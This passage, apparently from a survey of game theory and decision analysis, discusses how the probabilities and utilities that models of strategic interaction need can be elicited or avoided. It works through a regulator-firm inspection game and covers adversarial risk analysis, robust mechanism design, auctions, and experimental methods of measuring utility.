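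In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) tried to derive the common prior instead of assuming it, partly to answer Kadane and Larkey. In their model, a player who chooses a strategy also accepts a bet that pays the difference between that strategy's payoff and any alternative's. If an outside observer can never win money from the players as a group without risk, the players must act as if they had a common prior, and the outcome must have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. All four outcomes of the inspection game pass this test, so it does not help the regulator predict what the firm will do on a given day. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* extends the argument to games with unknown payoffs by supposing that players elicit each other's probabilities and utilities through the bets they accept, but a firm planning a violation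 has little reason to accept a bet that would reveal it.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Kadane and Larkey did not give the regulator a procedure for arriving at x, but adversarial risk analysis, which dates from 2009, does. The analyst first predicts what the other players will do and then solves the problem of the player she is advising. *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2002) quotes a passage in which the game theorist Roger Myerson described this order. Game-theoretic analysts usually solve all the players' problems together, like simultaneous equations.

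Banks and colleagues separate three things the advised player may be unsure of: what will result from a given pair of choices, what the opponent wants and believes, and how the opponent makes decisions. In the inspection game, a visit always detects a violation, so the result of each pair of choices is certain. The regulator's main uncertainty is about the firm's loss when caught, which the earlier sections took to be 8. The analysis then goes as follows:

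1. The regulator states its own utilities, which are −1, −6, 0 and −10 as before.
2. It puts a probability distribution on each unknown in the firm's problem. It takes the firm's gain of 4 from an undetected violation as known, but thinks the loss when caught, L, is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 12. It also needs a distribution for q, the firm's own probability of an inspection. Having no idea what the firm expects, it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
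3. A computer draws a value of L and a value of q and solves the firm's problem. The firm expects 4(1 − q) − Lq from violating and 0 from complying, and it takes the better option.
4. The computer repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which the firm violates is the regulator's x.
5. The regulator chooses its best action against x.

Five draws might look like this:

| Loss when caught (L) | Firm's probability of an inspection (q) | Firm's expected payoff from violating | Firm's choice |
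|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | Violates |
| 11 | 0.3 | −0.5 | Complies |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Violates |
| 6 | 0.6 | −2.0 | Complies |
| 9 | 0.8 | −6.4 | Complies |

The firm violates in two of the five draws. Over many draws, the share is about 0.35. The firm violates whenever L is below 4/q − 4, which is certain when q is below 1/4, impossible when q is above 1/2, and has probability 1/(2q) − 1 in between. Averaged over all values of q, the probability of a violation is half the natural logarithm of 2. The regulator then expects about −2.7 from inspecting and −3.5 from not inspecting, so it inspects.

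Steps 2 to 4 assume that the firm calculates. If the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the firm follows the rules without calculating, x falls to about 0.17 and the regulator should not inspect. Banks and colleagues allow any mixture of assumptions about how the opponent decides.

In the equilibrium of the corresponding Bayesian game, where the firm knows the regulator's distribution for L and each side knows that the other knows it, the regulator inspects with probability 5/12 and the firm violates only if its loss is below 5.6. Under the adversarial analysis, the regulator should instead inspect with certainty. That may be good advice for a single occasion. Repetition matters more on the subjective view, though, partly because a firm that saw the regulator inspect year after year would come to expect it, and the regulator's even spread of values for q would no longer be reasonable.

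The regulator could also have skipped the simulation and guessed that x was 35 per cent. Banks and colleagues prefer to build the forecast from its parts. Experiments are needed to test whether this makes forecasts of opponents more accurate, and whether experts can assess the utilities of an opponent they cannot question.

The analysis is simpler when the firm sees a binding inspection rate before it acts, because the regulator then needs no distribution for q. A rate just above 1/3 deters a firm that is known to lose 8. If L is instead spread from 4 to 12, the same rate leaves an even chance of a violation and gives the regulator an expected payoff of about −4.5. A rate just above 1/2 deters every firm in the range and raises the expected payoff to about −1/2, the highest any rate achieves. Banks and colleagues show that adversarial risk analysis and a Bayesian game give the same answer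 in sequential games of this kind. Each draw of the opponent's utilities and beliefs corresponds to a type, and the defender's distribution over the draws corresponds to the type prior. The airport police could therefore use their own probabilities for the attacker types and remain consistent with both theories.

### Where the regress stops

When the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, the advice depends on q, the firm's opinion about the regulator. Spreading q evenly from 0 to 1 was meant to express ignorance, but it affects the decision. If the regulator instead spreads q evenly from 1/4 to 3/4, the average is still 1/2, but x drops from 0.35 to 0.19 and the regulator should stay away.

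To improve on a guess about q, the regulator can model how the firm would predict the regulator's decision. This brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi's types were designed to avoid. Suppose the regulator believes that the firm knows the regulator's payoffs, and so knows that the regulator will inspect if x is above 1/5, but that the firm considers every value of x equally likely. The firm would then put the probability of an inspection at 4/5. At that probability, it would violate only if its loss was below 1, which the regulator has ruled out. The regulator therefore expects the firm to comply and should not inspect.

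The regulator chose to inspect when it assumed ignorance about q, but it chooses not to inspect when it assumes the same kind of ignorance one level deeper. If it reasons two levels further, its choice switches back to inspecting.

Banks and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the defender lacks the information to judge the next distribution, and using a non-informative distribution there, such as the even spreads above. They also cite studies in which people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent.

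Gmytrasiewicz, who designs software agents on the same principles, explicitly assumes that the chain is finite and ends it with what he calls no-information models. Equilibrium analysis instead assumes infinitely nested common knowledge. He sees an advantage in the finite chain because it gives one answer. In his example, two agents must each choose a point to observe from, and under common knowledge there are two equilibria and no rule for choosing between them. The inspection game has only one equilibrium, though, and there the finite chain leads to opposite advice depending on its length. An analyst who uses the method on a simultaneous game must therefore also elicit how many steps ahead the opponent is likely to think.

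### Counting the distributions

In *Insider threat modeling*, Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) apply adversarial risk analysis to employees who attack their own organisation, and claim that the method greatly reduces the elicitation. Citing a 2008 paper by Liu and colleagues, they count n − 1 probability distributions for a simultaneous game with n players, compared with n(n − 1) for a Bayesian game. That is 1 instead of 2 with two players, and 9 instead of 90 with ten. The Bayesian game needs more because it covers every player's beliefs about every other player, while adversarial risk analysis covers only the beliefs of the player receiving advice.

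The smaller number is right if the regulator states x directly. Building x from its parts required two distributions, one for L and one for q, and would have required a third if the regulator had been unsure how likely the firm thought detection was. Joshi and colleagues' procedure requires all three: the attacker's utilities, his probabilities for the results, and his probabilities for the defender's actions. Banks and colleagues list the inputs for each version of the method, including the defender's own utilities and probabilities. The defender needs five inputs if she treats the attacker as a level-1 thinker, and two more if she adds a level by modelling how he models her. A traditional game needs only four, though both sides must know them all. Banks and colleagues conclude that all the versions take significant effort.

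The difference grows with the number of opponents. To predict each of the n − 1 opponents, the defender needs one distribution for that opponent's utilities and one for its beliefs about each of the n − 1 players it faces. That makes (n − 1) + (n − 1)² = n(n − 1) distributions, or 9 + 81 = 90 with ten players. Modelling the opponents' beliefs just one level deep therefore eliminates the whole saving.

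The count of n − 1 also assumes that the opponents act independently. A regulator overseeing three firms, each of which complies or violates, needs three probabilities if the firms act independently. If one consultant advises all three, they may well violate together, and the regulator needs seven. Banks and colleagues suggest assuming a form of independence to keep the computation manageable.

But the figure for Bayesian games is too high when the players have a common prior. In the game with the tip, for example, three numbers specified both players' beliefs.

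The approach can also require a lot of computation. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, considers a defender and an attacker who each divide resources among several targets in steps of one tenth. With two targets, each side has 11 possible allocations, and an exact solution takes over a million computations. With five targets, each side has 1,001 allocations and an exact solution would take about 10 quadrillion computations, so the analyst has to rely on approximations.

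Adversarial risk analysis lets an analyst question only the party she is advising. Harsanyi's approach permits that too, but his standard model also requires that party to assume that the opponent shares the type prior. The inspection rate of 5/12 is an equilibrium only if the firm knows the probability distribution that the regulator assigns to the firm's loss. In an adversarial risk analysis, the regulator can believe that the firm doesn't know this distribution or is mistaken about it.

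## The view that a model should require as little information as possible

The advice from the adversarial analysis depended on the range the regulator allowed for the firm's probability of an inspection, and the regulator had no evidence for choosing one range over another. Some theorists and analysts respond to this kind of problem by working out which inputs a conclusion depends on. They then try to replace the inputs nobody can supply with weaker ones, or to find rules under which those inputs don't matter.

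*Who Needs to Know?* (2023) applies this idea to a player's knowledge of the other players' strategies. It groups together strategies that have the same best responses, and the player needs to know only which group the actual strategies belong to. For the regulator, the groups are violation rates below 1/5, exactly 1/5 and above 1/5.

### Payoffs that cannot affect the equilibrium

To find a best response, a player compares its own strategies while holding the others' choices fixed. If the firm complies, inspecting lowers the regulator's payoff by 1. If the firm violates, inspecting raises the regulator's payoff by 4, from −10 to −6. The firm gains 4 by violating when no inspector comes and loses 8 by violating when one does. Because each player's unit of utility is arbitrary, the equilibrium depends only on the ratios of these differences, 4 to 8 for the firm and 1 to 4 for the regulator.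 The inspection rate is 4/(4 + 8) = 1/3 and the violation rate is 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5.

In *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) make the same reduction, from eight payoffs to two numbers, for every nontrivial 2×2 game. They treat each number as an angle on a circle, so games with similar incentives lie close together.

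An elicitor could get each ratio with a single question. They would ask the firm how likely an inspection must be before a violation stops being worthwhile, and the regulator how likely a violation must be before an inspection is worthwhile. The firm's answer is 1/3 and the regulator's is 1/5.

The analyst can ignore any cost or benefit that a player's own choice does not affect. Suppose each violation also pollutes a river, which costs the regulator a further 50 whether or not it catches the firm. Its payoffs after a violation become −56 and −60, but the difference is still 4, so the equilibrium does not change. The analyst has to know how much harm an inspection prevents, but not how much harm a violation does. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that analysts can always rescale a player's payoffs, or add amounts that depend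 only on the others' choices, without changing the equilibria. No other way of transforming the payoffs one by one preserves the equilibria in every game, although some do in particular games.

Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein point out in lecture notes from 2001 that Bayesian games contain the same kind of surplus information. The regulator never chooses between facing an honest firm and an opportunist, so nobody needs to ask how strongly it would prefer the honest one.

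The saving is proportionally smaller in larger games. With n players and m strategies each, a player's mⁿ payoffs reduce to mⁿ − mⁿ⁻¹ − 1 numbers. Across all players, a game with three players and four strategies each requires 141 numbers instead of 192, and one with ten players and two strategies each requires 5,110 instead of 10,240.

The ratios are also not enough for every question. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that games with the same best responses can differ in what the players get in equilibrium and in what each can guarantee itself. For example, a private inspector might not mind violations, pay 1 for each visit and earn 5 for each catch. This inspector's ratio is also 1 to 4, so if neither side sees the other's choice, the inspection and violation rates are the same as with the regulator. But if each inspector can commit to a rate that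 the firm sees in advance, the regulator chooses a rate just above 1/3 to prevent violations, while the private inspector chooses one just below 1/3 to encourage them and earns about 4/3 on average. An analyst who had elicited only the ratios would not know which of these rates to recommend.

### Rankings instead of utilities

In a pure-strategy equilibrium, no player randomises. To check whether a cell of the payoff table is one, an analyst needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes, because the test is whether either player would rather switch strategies. According to *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019), two games have the same pure equilibria if the players rank their strategies the same way in both, but the games must match more closely to have the same mixed equilibria.

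If only the players' rankings of the outcomes matter, there are a limited number of games with two players and two strategies each. A player who is never indifferent between outcomes can rank the four in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. Treating games that differ only in the order of the rows or columns as the same leaves 144, and ignoring which player is which leaves 78. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published this classification in 1966. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) divides the 78 into 21 games in which the players agree on the best outcome and 57 in which they do not. If players may be indifferent, the total rises to 726. This larger set includes the inspection game, which is not among the 78 because the firm does not care whether an inspector visits while it is complying.

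An even coarser description records only which strategy, if either, a player prefers against each choice of the other. For two players with two strategies each, there are 3⁴ = 81 such patterns. Marris and colleagues find that these reduce to 15 kinds of game when patterns that differ only in the labels of players and strategies are treated as the same. The inspection game is what they call a cycle, in which at least one player always wants to switch strategies.

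*TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, counts the pure equilibria in the 144 games. Of these games, 108 have exactly one, which rankings are enough to identify. Another 18 have two, so the analyst needs a further reason to expect one rather than the other. The remaining 18 have none, so the players have to randomise and the analyst has to elicit utilities. If the firm disliked visits even slightly, the inspection game would be one of these last 18.

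The graph model for conflict resolution, which engineers and operations researchers use for disputes, does not require utilities. In *Categorical Approach to Conflict Resolution* (2023), the analyst lists the parties, the possible states of the dispute, the moves between states that each party controls, and each party's preferences between states. These preferences need not form a consistent order, so a party may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that the standard relations between the model's tests of stability still hold when a party cannot compare some states.

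Under the simplest of these tests, a state is stable if no party can move to one it prefers, and the inspection game has no such state. Under sequential stability, a party also does not move if another party could respond by improving its own position in a way that leaves the first party no better off than at the start.

| State | Tempting move | The other side's answer | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
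| No inspection, firm complies | The firm violates | The regulator inspects, and the firm is worse off than before | Yes |
| Inspection, firm complies | The regulator stops inspecting | The firm violates, and the regulator is worse off than before | Yes |
| Inspection, firm violates | The firm complies | The regulator stops inspecting, which does the firm no harm | No |
| No inspection, firm violates | The regulator inspects | The firm complies, which suits the regulator | No |

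Rankings alone therefore support a prediction that the firm will comply, but not a prediction about inspections. The compliance prediction assumes that the regulator would find out about a violation, since a firm that can pollute in secret has no reason to fear a response.

Rankings are easier to state than utilities, but analysts don't always collect them from the parties. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) analyses the contest between MMCD and SD, two disc formats that preceded the DVD. The analyst reconstructed the rankings by sorting the states according to what each camp had done and what a third party had announced, and ordering them by a few general principles, the same for both camps. Other researchers have restored some of the detail that rankings omit. *State Definition for Conflict Analysis with Four-valued Logic* (2022) cites versions of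 the graph model with strengths of preference, fuzzy preferences and probabilistic preferences.

### Wilson's criticism

Dropping probabilities is harder, because a player who does not know the others' types seems to need some view of how likely each type is. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson objected to how much theorists assumed about such views, in a passage that Bergemann and Morris (2012) quote in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. He thought game theory was good at analysing trading rules, which the participants really do all know, but deficient where it treated other things as common knowledge, such as one person's probabilities about another's preferences. He expected progress to depend on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that a useful analysis requires.

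Harsanyi's types can represent such doubts to any depth, so the criticism applies mostly to how economists used them. Morris (2018) argues in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously* that Harsanyi had shown how to do without common knowledge of beliefs, but that economists brought it back by working with small sets of types. If the types are independent, for example, every player knows what every other player believes about everyone's type. But a model with enough types to avoid this would require an elicitor to ask about more beliefs than anyone could report.

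One way to avoid eliciting a type prior is to require a stronger kind of equilibrium. In an ex post equilibrium, each type's strategy would still be a best response if the player learned all the others' types, provided the others kept to their strategies. This condition must hold separately for every combination of types, so the type prior plays no part in it. Izmalkov (2005), in *Bayesian-Nash games*, places ex post equilibrium between the ordinary equilibrium of a Bayesian game and an equilibrium in dominant strategies, in which each player's strategy is best whatever the others do. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) points out the practical advantage that a player who spies on the others' information has no reason to change its report.

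The inspection game with a sensitive and a hardened firm has no ex post equilibrium, so an analyst who insists on one gets no prediction. The only equilibrium inspection rate would be 1/3 if the regulator knew the firm was sensitive and 1/2 if it knew the firm was hardened. The regulator has to choose a single rate without knowing which type it faces, and no rate is right for both.

### Two auctions

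The rules of a game can determine whether the prior matters. Suppose two people submit sealed bids for an object, and the higher bid wins. Each knows her own value for the object, a number v between 0 and 1, but not the other's.

In a second-price auction with two bidders, the winner pays the loser's bid. A bidder with a value of 0.6 should bid 0.6. Her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins, and she gains from winning only when the other bid is below 0.6. If she bids 0.5 and the other bids 0.55, she loses an object she could have had for 0.05 less than its value to her. If she bids 0.7 and the other bids 0.65, she wins and overpays by 0.05. Bidding her value avoids both mistakes whatever the other bidder does, so it is a dominant strategy, and she needs no opinion about the other bidder's value or reasoning.

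In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. Bidding her full value would earn her nothing, so she bids less, by an amount that depends on the competition. Suppose there are two bidders, each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the other bidder bids half his value. A bid of b beats him if his value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. If her value is v, her expected gain is (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2, so both bidding half their value is an equilibrium.

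Now suppose high values are more common, so that the probability of a value below v is v². If the other bidder bids two thirds of his value, a bid of b beats him when his value is below 3b/2, which has probability 9b²/4. The expected gain is (v − b) × 9b²/4. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2vb − 3b² = 0, so the best bid is 2v/3.

| Prior | Second-price bid at v = 0.6 | First-price bid at v = 0.6 | Seller's expected revenue from either auction |
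|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| Probability v² of a value below v | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8/15 |

An analyst advising a bidder in the second-price auction needs only the bidder's value, but in the first-price auction she also needs the prior and some assurance that the other bidder has the same one.

The seller's expected revenue is the same under the second-price rules, but this equality also depends on the small set of types. Bergemann and Morris describe work in which Hanming Fang and Morris gave each bidder a noisy signal of the other's value. The equality then failed, and neither auction raised more revenue in every case.

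Bidders don't need to know the prior under second-price rules, but a seller who wants the highest expected revenue still needs it to set a reserve price, the lowest bid she will accept. The best reserve is 1/2 under the uniform prior and about 0.58 under the other.

### Choosing rules that work under any prior

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how to choose a game's rules. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, ask what a designer must do to get the intended result in equilibrium whatever the players believe about one another, including their beliefs about beliefs. In many settings, this is equivalent to requiring an ex post equilibrium, for example when the designer wants one definite result for each combination of types, or when she can use money payments without restriction. If each player's payoff depends only on that player's own type, as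 in the auctions above, the requirement becomes an equilibrium in dominant strategies.

The binding inspection rate of just above 1/2, which deterred every firm in the adversarial analysis, works in the same way. The regulator needs no type prior to predict that both the sensitive and the hardened firm will comply. At exactly 1/2, the hardened firm would be indifferent. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes two ways of handling such ties. The indifferent party does what the designer would like under the "benevolence hypothesis", and what the designer would like least under the guaranteed criterion. A small extra incentive usually removes the difference between the two.

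A rate just above 1/3 is better for the regulator than the higher rate only if the probability of a hardened firm is below 1/50. Critics can say that advising the higher rate is too cautious, since the lower one would be enough for a sensitive firm. But the lower rate gives the regulator −1/3 if the firm is sensitive and −26/3 if the firm is hardened and violates, while the higher rate gives −1/2 on average. A regulator who knows that the probability of a hardened firm is at least 1/50 therefore doesn't need a more exact figure.

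Alex Gershkov and colleagues gave a more general reply in 2013, which is the background to *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (2026). They assumed that types are independent, that each type is a single number affecting only that player's payoff, and that utilities are linear in that number. Under those conditions, one can replace any rules that work given a particular prior with rules that use dominant strategies and give every type the same expected utility as before.

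The equivalence that Bergemann and Morris proved does not hold in some settings where the players' payments must balance. In those settings, a designer who insists on ex post equilibrium may give up results that she could have achieved whatever the players believed. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* cites a related finding about a buyer and a seller who trade repeatedly. No rules can secure every worthwhile trade if both must be willing to take part and report honestly whatever the other's type, and no outsider covers a deficit.

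A set of rules may also have unintended equilibria. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) exclude these, whatever the players believe, by also requiring, roughly, that no player's preferences depend too strongly on the others' private information.

Some designers use only the part of the prior they trust. *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (2016) considers a seller who knows how likely each value of an object is, perhaps from past sales, but not what the bidders have learned about the particular object for sale. The aim is to find rules that guarantee good revenue whatever the bidders know.

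A different objection, raised in *Stable Mechanisms* (2026), is that rules chosen in ignorance may produce the information that makes them obsolete. In a second-price auction, honest bids reveal the bidders' values. After a few hundred sales, a seller who set her reserve price for the worst case knows roughly how values are distributed and has no reason to keep planning for the worst. The regulator's rate of just over 1/2 does not become obsolete in this way, because every firm complies and the regulator never learns from the record how many of them are hardened.

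### Intervals and sets

An expert who will not give a probability may still give a range. Novikov describes a Russian research tradition, dating from 1969, that represents uncertainty about types as a set of possibilities without probabilities and judges a plan by its worst result across that set.

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas built a theory of games on the same principle in 2006. In their robust games, all the players know the set of possible payoffs, and each chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff. Every ex post equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the robust game. Unlike an ex post equilibrium, a robust equilibrium always exists if the game is finite and the set of possible payoffs is bounded, which answers the complaint that the analyst may be left with no prediction.

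Suppose the firm in the inspection game knows its loss when caught, but the regulator knows only that the loss is between 4 and 12. The regulator's worst case is a firm that loses only 4, since that firm is the most willing to violate. If the regulator inspected less than half the time, such a firm would violate for certain, and the regulator would want to inspect every time. If the regulator inspected more than half the time, no firm would violate, and the regulator would want to stop inspecting. The equilibrium inspection rate is therefore 1/2, compared with 5/12 in the Bayesian game where every loss from 4 to 12 is equally likely.

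Which end of the penalty range is the cautious one to use depends on who doesn't know the penalty. Suppose a court will set it later, so the firm doesn't know its loss either. A firm that plans for the worst assumes it will lose 12, and an inspection rate of 4/(4 + 12) = 1/4 is enough to make it indifferent. The elicitor therefore has to find out what the firm knows about its penalty before she can use the range.

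In 2013, Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues applied intervals to security games like the one at Los Angeles airport. The police give a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, so under any schedule his expected payoff at each target is also a range. Suppose these ranges are 3 to 6 at terminal A, 5 to 8 at terminal B and 1 to 4 at terminal C. The attacker expects at least 5 at B and at most 4 at C, so he won't attack C, but he might attack A or B. The police assume he will attack whichever of the two would hurt them more, and choose the schedule that makes this worst case least bad.

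Such schedules require more coverage when the ranges are wide. In the earlier airport example with exact payoffs, covering the target three quarters of the time was enough to deter the attacker. If experts will say only that he gains between 20 and 40 at an uncovered target and loses between 5 and 15 at a covered one, the coverage needed could be anything from 4/7 to 8/9. A cautious police force has to provide 8/9, which leaves fewer teams for other targets.

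An analyst can also specify a range of beliefs instead of a single one. In *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) start with a single belief π and allow every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to π and weight ε to any other belief. Setting ε = 0 gives the Bayesian model, and ε = 1 represents complete ignorance. They require honest reporting to be best under every belief in the set. In standard auction settings, where values vary continuously and higher values do not reduce a bidder's chance of winning, any ε above zero, however small, leaves only ex post rules such as the second-price auction.

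This strengthens the case for simple rules where they exist. But Philippe Jehiel and colleagues used the same model to show that suitable rules almost never exist when each bidder's information has several dimensions and affects the others' values. In those settings, a designer who distrusts the prior even slightly has no rule to recommend, so she must either rely on the prior to some extent or choose a less ambitious aim.

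Using ranges also requires judgement, because the answer may depend on a single endpoint. In the robust inspection game, raising the largest possible loss from 12 to 100 leaves the inspection rate at 1/2, while lowering the smallest from 4 to 2 raises it to 2/3. The elicitor can therefore ignore the top of the range and concentrate on the bottom. This saves work if the law sets a minimum fine, from which an expert can estimate the smallest loss. But if the smallest loss is only an expert's guess, the regulator's policy depends on the most extreme value the expert was willing to give.

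## Can utilities be measured well enough?

The inspection rate in the robust game depended on the smallest loss the firm might suffer when caught. An elicitor who can question the firm may be able to measure the loss instead of guessing its minimum. Decision analysts have several methods, most of which ask a person to compare gambles, and experimenters have tested them since the 1940s. If an opponent refuses to be interviewed, the analyst has to rely on experts or a record of the opponent's past actions.

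### The standard gamble

The standard gamble compares an outcome that is certain with a gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. The elicitor varies p, the chance of the best outcome, until the person has no preference between the two. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, then

u(certain outcome) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

In the inspection game, the firm's best outcome is an undetected violation and its worst is a detected one. An elicitor could assign these utilities of 1 and 0, then ask whether the firm would rather comply or violate at different chances of being caught. The firm would rather comply if the chance is one in two, and violate if it is one in ten. After a few more questions, the elicitor finds that the firm is indifferent when the chance is 1/3. Violating then has a 2/3 chance of going undetected, so complying has utility 2/3.

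This answer is enough to determine the inspection rate. If the regulator inspects with probability y, a firm that violates has an expected utility of 1 − y, which equals 2/3 when y is 1/3. The original payoffs of 4, 0 and −8 give the same rate because 0 lies two thirds of the way from −8 to 4. A hardened firm, whose lowest payoff is −4 instead of −8, would answer 1/2.

The method assumes that people understand probabilities and weight them correctly. Many people value certainty more than expected utility theory allows, a tendency psychologists call the certainty effect. A firm with this tendency needs a higher chance of escaping detection before it will give up the certain outcome of complying, so the elicitor overestimates its utility for complying.

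### The certainty equivalent

An elicitor can also keep the gamble fixed and vary the certain outcome. If a person is indifferent between S for certain and a gamble that gives G with probability p and L otherwise, then

u(S) = p × u(G) + (1 − p) × u(L).

Suppose a firm faces an even chance of a €1 million fine or no fine, and would pay up to €600,000 to settle. If no fine has utility 1 and the full fine has utility 0, a €600,000 fine has utility 1/2. The elicitor then asks for the most the firm would pay to avoid an even chance of a €600,000 fine or none, and a fine of that amount has utility 3/4. A few such questions give a curve from which the elicitor can read the utility of any fine up to €1 million. She can't vary compliance by amount, so she also has to find the sum of money that the firm considers as good as complying.

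The certainty effect also distorts these answers, because the firm may overpay to be rid of the risk, and an error in the first answer carries over into the next question. *Lottery Equivalents*, a note from 1986, lists both problems and adds that the utility curve depends on which probabilities the elicitor uses. It proposes comparing two gambles, so that neither option is certain. Suppose a person is indifferent between a chance p of X and a chance q of x, where both gambles otherwise pay nothing. If getting nothing has utility 0, then u(x) = (p/q)u(X). The elicitor still has to assume that the person weights the outcomes by p and q as stated.

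### The trade-off method

In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, introduced a method that removes the probabilities from the calculation. They tried it on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined that they had one of two diseases but could not tell which. They had to choose between a common operation and a new one, and how long they would live depended on the disease:

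| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | Y years |

Each participant stated the value of Y that made the operations equally good. The experimenters then replaced the 6 years with that answer and asked for a new Y, and they did this until they had four answers. Let q be the probability of disease 2. Indifference in the first round means that

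q × u(Y) + (1 − q) × u(2) = q × u(6) + (1 − q) × u(5),

which rearranges to

q × [u(Y) − u(6)] = (1 − q) × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand side is the same in every round, so each answer has the same amount of utility more than the one before, whatever q is. Wakker and Deneffe never gave participants a value for q. The usable answers, from 41 participants, averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has utility 0 and 31.5 years has utility 1, the answers in between have utilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The steps grow from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so an extra year was worth less the longer people already expected to live.

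The method works even if a person misjudges q, as long as she misjudges it the same way each time. An elicitor could therefore ask a firm about fines that depend on an event nobody has put a probability on, such as whether the market rises.

It takes one more question than the older methods, and participants found the questions harder at first. Each answer is also the starting point for the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and equally large, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth answer to be three times that in the first. An elicitor can check for accumulated error by repeating the sequence with other figures in place of the 2 and 5 years. Some participants also took short cuts. In the paper's two experiments, 16 of 81 added the same amount each time, while 20 answered the certainty-equivalent questions by working out the average.

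### Outcomes with several parts

The regulator cares about the cost of a visit and the harm done by a violation, and may find it hard to judge both at once. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard guide to such cases. The elicitor scores each part of the outcome from 0 to 1 and then finds how much weight each part deserves. For two parts with scores a and b and weights k₁ and k₂,

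u = k₁a + k₂b + (1 − k₁ − k₂)ab.

The formula holds if the person's preferences between gambles on one part do not depend on the level of the other.

Each weight comes from a standard gamble. The regulator's best outcome is no visit and no violation, and its worst is a visit that misses a violation, a loss of 11. The elicitor offers the regulator a choice between a gamble on these two outcomes and a guaranteed visit to a compliant firm, and asks what chance of the best outcome would make the two options equally good. The answer, 10/11, is the weight on avoiding harm. Replacing the guaranteed outcome with an undetected violation and no visit gives 1/11, the weight on avoiding a visit. The weights sum to 1, so the last term of the formula disappears.

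If detection halves the harm and the regulator gives half the harm a score of 1/2, inspecting a firm that violates has utility 10/11 × 1/2, or 5/11. The other three outcomes in the table have utilities 10/11, 1 and 1/11. These four utilities are the original payoffs of −6, −1, 0 and −10, rescaled so that −11 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1.

Small errors in the weights can have large effects. If the regulator had answered 9/11 and 2/11, inspecting a compliant firm would lower its utility by 4/22 and inspecting a violator would raise it by 5/22. It would then inspect only if the probability of a violation was at least 4/9, instead of 1/5. The weights can also depend on how the elicitor divides up the outcome. Martin Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that people gave an objective more weight when it was split into several smaller ones. A regulator who considers "harm to fish", "harm to swimmers"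 and "harm to drinking water" may therefore inspect more readily than one who considers "pollution".

*Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* tested such assessments on air pollution policies that differed in cost to consumers and in how many people fell ill or died. Participants' direct assessments of the outcomes were quite reliable over two weeks. This rules out careless answers, but a person who weighs deaths against costs in a biased way could give the same biased answer twice.

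### Do the methods agree?

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee ran the first experiment to measure utility from real bets, at Harvard in 1949. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, describes how ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard played a form of poker with dice. A card showed a hand, and a player could refuse the bet or try to beat the hand by rolling five dice. If he bet, he either won a stated sum of up to about $5 or lost 5 cents. The experimenters told the players the odds and offered each bet several times. If a player accepted a bet half the time, the experimenters treated him as indifferent between accepting and refusing it.

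They gave refusing a bet a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. If a player is indifferent between refusing a bet and accepting it, and the bet wins with probability p and otherwise loses 5 cents, the sum he stands to win has utility (1 − p)/p. For example, when p is 1/3, that sum has a utility of 2.

Mosteller and Nogee obtained utility curves for all but one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets. They called the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though generally in the right direction.

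Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, made three criticisms of the experiment. First, players chose between taking a bet and sitting out, so enjoyment of gambling would distort the results. Second, the calculation assumed that players took the odds at face value. If players had instead valued money in proportion to its amount and misjudged the odds, the same data would have measured their misjudgement. Third, the experiment had no systematic check that the measured utilities were consistent with one another. Davidson and colleagues went on to measure utilities and beliefs together.

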